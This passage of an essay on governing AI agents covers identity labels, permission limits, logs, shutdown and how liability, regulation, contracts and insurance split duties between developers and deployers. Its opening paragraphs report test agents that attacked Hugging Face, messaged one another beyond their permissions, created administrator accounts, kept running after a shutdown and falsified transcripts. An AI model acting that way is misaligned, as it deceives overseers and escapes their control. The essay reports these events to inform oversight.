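An identity record would link each agent to the company or person responsible for it. This would have helped OpenAI, which gave many of its agents the same credential for the software store. It would also help a shop trace the agent that took the voucher. But companies resist labels. Perplexity refused to label its assistant, and a compulsory label would make it easy for Amazon, which sells its own goods and advertising, to shut out a rival's shopping agent. The label could also help websites follow a person's agent around the internet. A code that reveals the deployer to the website, but reveals the user only through a court order, would reduce this privacy problem. Criminals can still run an open-weight model without any label.

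Permission limits act earlier. A deployer could let an agent compare prices freely but require the user's approval before it logs in, pays or sends personal information. These limits expose little about the user, and the deployer can enforce them outside the model. They slow agents down, though, and people who see constant requests may approve them without reading. Their effectiveness also depends on the software that enforces them. METR found that OpenAI's agents could send one another messages with only the minimal permission to install software.

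Activity logs are the best evidence after an incident. Without the messages and transcripts, investigators would have known that someone attacked Hugging Face but probably not why. However, the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. METR found successful falsification, all of it minor, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed. A company should therefore record commands on a separate system that the agent cannot write to.

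A complete log of a customer's agent would also be a detailed record of that person's life. Perplexity's assistant works from pictures of the screen, which could show medical appointments, bank balances or messages from other people who never agreed to be monitored. Most disputes do not require that much detail, so a law could require companies to keep the time, the website, the account used and the action taken for a limited period, and leave out the page contents unless there is a specific sign of harm. Investigators would sometimes lose useful evidence, including the agent's reasoning, but a hacker who stole the logs would also get less private information.

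Stopping an agent involves more than switching it off. OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after investigating the alarm of 19 July. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The company reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. It now expects staff to pause an activity within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts unless they can show that the alarm is false.

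Cloud providers could shut down agents that their operators do not stop, but each provider may see only a small part of an attack. OpenAI's agents worked through a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, stored files in an account at another firm and passed commands through Hugging Face itself. Modal could have cut off its customer, but the customer had done nothing wrong. To see the whole attack, the providers would have had to share information about their customers or inspect their customers' work, which could expose patients' records or a company's secrets.

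A narrower power would avoid much of that intrusion. A provider could suspend a particular program when it sees clear signs of an attack or receives a credible report from the victim. It could then tell the customer why and offer a quick review by a person. The review matters because an agent defending a hospital's network can look much like one attacking it.

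## How a duty at one stage changes behaviour at the others

Both the developer and the deployer could have prevented the theft of the $50 voucher. If the law makes only the developer pay for such thefts, the deployer has less reason to restrict what its agent does. If only the deployer pays, the developer has less reason to fix the model. Lawmakers who put a duty on one company therefore have to consider how the other will react.

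### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

In his influential 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It can often do this by making the loss fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, known as the "cheapest cost avoider" or least-cost avoider. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* criticises parts of the argument but still ranks the book as the most important work on tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) in fifty years. The EU AI Act's division of duties follows similar reasoning.

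Suppose a medical chatbot has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 100. The developer can cut the risk by 60 per cent by spending 20 on better training. The deployer can cut it by 50 per cent by spending 10 on a filter for dangerous doses. If both companies act, each cut applies to the risk left by the other, so the risk falls to 2 per cent.

If neither company acts, the total cost is the expected harm of 100. If only the developer acts, the total is 60, which is 40 in expected harm plus 20 for the precaution, and it is also 60 if only the deployer acts. If both act, the total is 50, which is 20 in expected harm plus 30 for the precautions. The total is lowest when both companies act, so looking for a single least-cost avoider misses the best result.

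Dividing the damages between the developer and the deployer does not lead both to take precautions either. Once the deployer has acted, the developer's precaution reduces the expected harm from 50 to 20. The developer will spend 20 to prevent this 30 of harm only if it has to pay at least two-thirds of the damages. Similarly, the deployer will spend 10 to prevent 20 of harm only if it has to pay at least half, and these two shares add up to more than the total damages.

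A negligence rule can solve this problem by making a company liable for all the harm if it alone skipped a reasonable precaution. The developer could then avoid an expected liability of 50 by spending 20 on precautions, and the deployer could avoid one of 40 by spending 10. If both take care, the victim bears the remaining expected harm of 20 unless the law assigns that loss to somebody else. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) studies how to divide this loss.

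This solution requires a court to know what each precaution would have cost and achieved, which the companies may not know about each other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that a rule blaming the least-cost avoider can then lead both parties to take too little care. Neither can predict whom the court will blame, and each party's precautions also protect the other from liability, so each has a reason to leave the precautions to the other.

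### Companies that cannot pay

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability after an accident with safety regulation beforehand. Liability has an advantage when companies know more than officials about the risks and precautions. It also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only when something goes wrong. Regulation has an advantage when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because the harm is hard to trace or is spread thinly over many people, and when the company responsible could not pay for the harm.

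*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of officials knowing too little to regulate AI well. A draft of the EU AI Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which nobody can check without already knowing the truth the data should represent. The paper proposes relying mainly on liability, divided between developers and deployers according to where the harm came from. But many businesses that build products on other companies' models are small, and they could cause harm far greater than the value of everything they own.

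Suppose only the deployer is liable for the chatbot, and it has assets of 80. Damages of 1,000 would bankrupt it, but it would lose only 80. Its expected payment is therefore 8 if it does nothing and 4 if it installs the filter. The filter would save it 4 and cost 10, so it does not install it. The developer is not liable and has no reason to act either. The total cost returns to 100, of which the victim bears 92.

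Liability alone would give the deployer enough reason to install the filter only if it had assets of at least 200. Raising the damages would not help, because the deployer already cannot pay them. A safety rule could work, since the penalty can be smaller than the harm. If an inspector reliably found missing filters and imposed a fine of 15, the deployer could afford the fine but would prefer to spend 10 on the filter.

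### When a weak rule lowers safety

Even a rule that the deployer can afford to follow may change what the developer does. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) analyses this with game theory. In its game, a "generalist" (G, roughly the developer) makes a general-purpose model, and a "domain specialist" (D, roughly the deployer) adapts it for a particular market.

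The regulator first announces minimum levels of safety, θ_G for the developer and θ_D for the deployer. The developer then invests, giving the model performance α₀ and safety β₀. The deployer sees the result and can raise these levels to α₁ and β₁, but cannot lower them. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue r from the finished product, and the deployer receives the rest. If either company stays out, both earn nothing. Their profits are:

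U_G = δr(α₁, β₁) − φ₀(α₀, β₀)

U_D = (1 − δ)r(α₁, β₁) − φ₁(α₁, β₁; α₀, β₀)

Here φ₀ and φ₁ are the two companies' investment costs. The law requires β₀ ≥ θ_G and β₁ ≥ θ_D, so the deployer's minimum applies to the finished product rather than to the deployer's own contribution.

An earlier version by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) leaves out performance, which makes the effect easier to calculate. Revenue is proportional to safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds:

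U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Without regulation, the developer chooses β₀ = δr/2c₀ and the deployer adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁. If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.50.

Now suppose the law requires only the deployer to reach 0.49, and the product is already safer than that. The developer knows that the deployer must make up any shortfall before it can sell the product, so it cuts its own safety investment to zero. The deployer then raises safety only to the legal minimum, which leaves the product less safe than before. The developer loses a little revenue but saves much more on safety work.

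Safety can fall by more than 0.01. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces the product's safety to that minimum. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because cutting safety that far would lose the developer more revenue than it saved.

| Developer's minimum | Deployer's minimum | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
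| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | Almost 0 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule for the deployer alone doubles safety in this example, but the developer takes all the profit. If the law also sets a minimum for the developer, the product is just as safe and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Both gain if they each invest more, but without the law neither could trust the other to keep a promise to do so.

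In the version with safety alone, a rule on the deployer backfires if and only if the required minimum is below the safety of the unregulated product and the developer earns more by leaving the deployer to do the bare minimum. A minimum that backfires exists whenever both companies receive some of the revenue. The 2026 paper extends this result to products with both performance and safety, provided that costs are quadratic and the companies would invest in both without regulation. A law that binds both companies can also backfire if the deployer's minimum is too weak, but one that binds only the developer cannot.

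In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might check less carefully because they expect the restaurants to find any bad food.

The 2026 paper proves that rules can backfire but does not measure how often they do. In simulations where the companies could bargain over their shares of revenue, only a narrow set of rules backfired, and these reduced safety modestly. A wider set of rules benefited both companies. The paper also does not compare legal tools, such as taxes and product liability.

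The model leaves out competition. A deployer that could choose among several developers might reject one that had cut back on safety work. In a June 2025 draft, Laufer and colleagues list competition among developers and among deployers as questions for later research. The model also leaves out lawsuits by injured people. *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that tort law applies to software unless a statute says otherwise. A developer that cut back on safety work might therefore have to pay damages.

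A more doubtful assumption is that the deployer can replace whatever safety work the developer leaves out. A health company can add a filter for dangerous doses, but it probably cannot retrain an AI model that invents medical facts. If no product would be good enough to sell without the developer's safety work, the developer cannot save money by skipping it. The theoretical model also leaves out deployers that make a product less safe, as sometimes happens with fine-tuning.

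The backfiring effect also depends on customers being willing to pay for safety. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford sold seat belts as a $9 extra in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage from its safety campaign. If customers will pay nothing for safety, the unregulated companies in the model provide none, so a minimum standard cannot make the product less safe. The model therefore supports avoiding a lax standard that applies only to deployers, but it gives little reason to oppose strict rules on use.

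### Contracts, indemnities and insurance

Companies can share the cost of a duty in ways the law did not specify. Suppose only the deployer is liable for the medical chatbot, and it can pay the full damages. After installing its filter, it still expects to pay 50 in damages. Better training by the developer would reduce that to 20 and cost the developer 20, so the deployer would pay up to 30 for it. If they agree on 25, both companies take care and the total cost falls to 50, even though the law put no duty on the developer.

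This works only if the deployer can check that the developer has done the work. A small business that has to accept a large developer's standard terms may get neither the work nor evidence that it was done. When thousands of deployers use the same model, each may wait for another to pay for an improvement that would help them all.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims over the output, as long as they kept the tools' filters on. This gives Microsoft, which designs the filters, a reason to make them work. But an indemnity covers losses only up to what the company that gives it can pay. If a deployer with assets of 80 promises to cover a developer's damages of 1,000, the developer will recover at most 80.

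A contract between companies also does not stop an injured person from suing whichever company the law makes liable. That company must then try to recover the money from its business partner. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit their liability to injured people. Nobody can transfer a prison sentence, and courts often refuse to enforce promises to cover losses from deliberate wrongdoing. A developer can hire a laboratory to run a legally required safety test, but the regulator can still punish the developer if the laboratory never runs it.

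Insurance can compensate victims when a company could not pay them itself. A deployer with assets of 80 would not buy full cover voluntarily, because it expects to lose only 8 without insurance and the cover would cost about 100. If the law made insurance compulsory, as it usually does for drivers, an insurer might charge 100 to a deployer without the filter and 50 to one with it. The deployer would then spend 10 on the filter to save 50 on insurance, and the victim would receive full compensation.

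The insurer has to be able to tell careful deployers from careless ones. If it charges them all the same, victims still get paid but deployers have no reason to install the filter. Insurers may also refuse to cover the worst harms. Most insured houses won't burn down on the same day, but a flaw in a popular model could injure the customers of thousands of deployers at once. Some small deployers could not afford the premium, including ones whose products do more good than harm.

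### Should providers answer for their users?

In *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review, Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against holding developers liable for what users do. He was responding to the FAIRR Act, a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

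A stockbroker that uses a general-purpose model already has a compliance department and knows which trades it plans to make. Solowey thinks even an amateur investor can manage the legal risk more cheaply than the provider, because advice about one known transaction costs less than a programme to prevent every possible violation. Victims would still prefer to sue the provider because it has more money, so the provider would regularly pay for other people's offences. Solowey also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's warning that full liability for every output would probably bankrupt providers.

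The main reply is that a liable developer can give deployers a reason to take care through its prices or conditions of access. Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot is liable for all the harm. After improving the chatbot's training, it expects to pay 40 in damages, or 20 if the deployer also installs the filter. It can include these costs in its prices and charge deployers with the filter 20 less. A deployer would spend 10 on the filter to get that discount. The developer could also require the filter as a condition of access. In either case, both companies take care, and the victim can sue a company that is able to pay.

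This reply is persuasive for a hosted model with business customers, whose precautions the developer can inspect. It is less persuasive when the customers are millions of individuals. To charge careless users more, the developer would have to monitor users' conversations. If it charged everyone the same, harmless users would pay for the others' violations.

*Principles for Product Liability With Application to AI* suggests a distinction between users' mistakes and their malice. Designing a product to prevent a common mistake is often cheap, because the maker does it once and every user is spared constant vigilance. Designing against malice is much harder, because a determined user will look for a way round each safeguard. That user could also easily avoid the harm by not causing it.

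Courts often cannot reach a malicious user, which is one reason for gatekeeper liability. Segal (2026) argues that courts focus too much on users in cases involving medical AI, self-driving cars and credit scoring, and neglect the companies that control a system's data and design and can see its risks across a whole population.

Solowey has the better argument when a stockbroker deliberately asks for a misleading prospectus, but it is much weaker when a model repeatedly gives honest investors the same false account of the law, because the developer can correct the mistake once for everybody. The FAIRR Act's exemption for reasonable precautions made it less severe than the full liability Cowen described, although Solowey notes that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission had interpreted the bill as imposing strict liability. The bill would also have treated the provider as having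 the intent that securities law requires, which is hard to justify if the provider never knew what the user was doing.

An open-weight developer could not pass these costs on in the same way, because it does not charge for the model. Making it pay for every user's violation would therefore probably discourage open release, as Howell expected.
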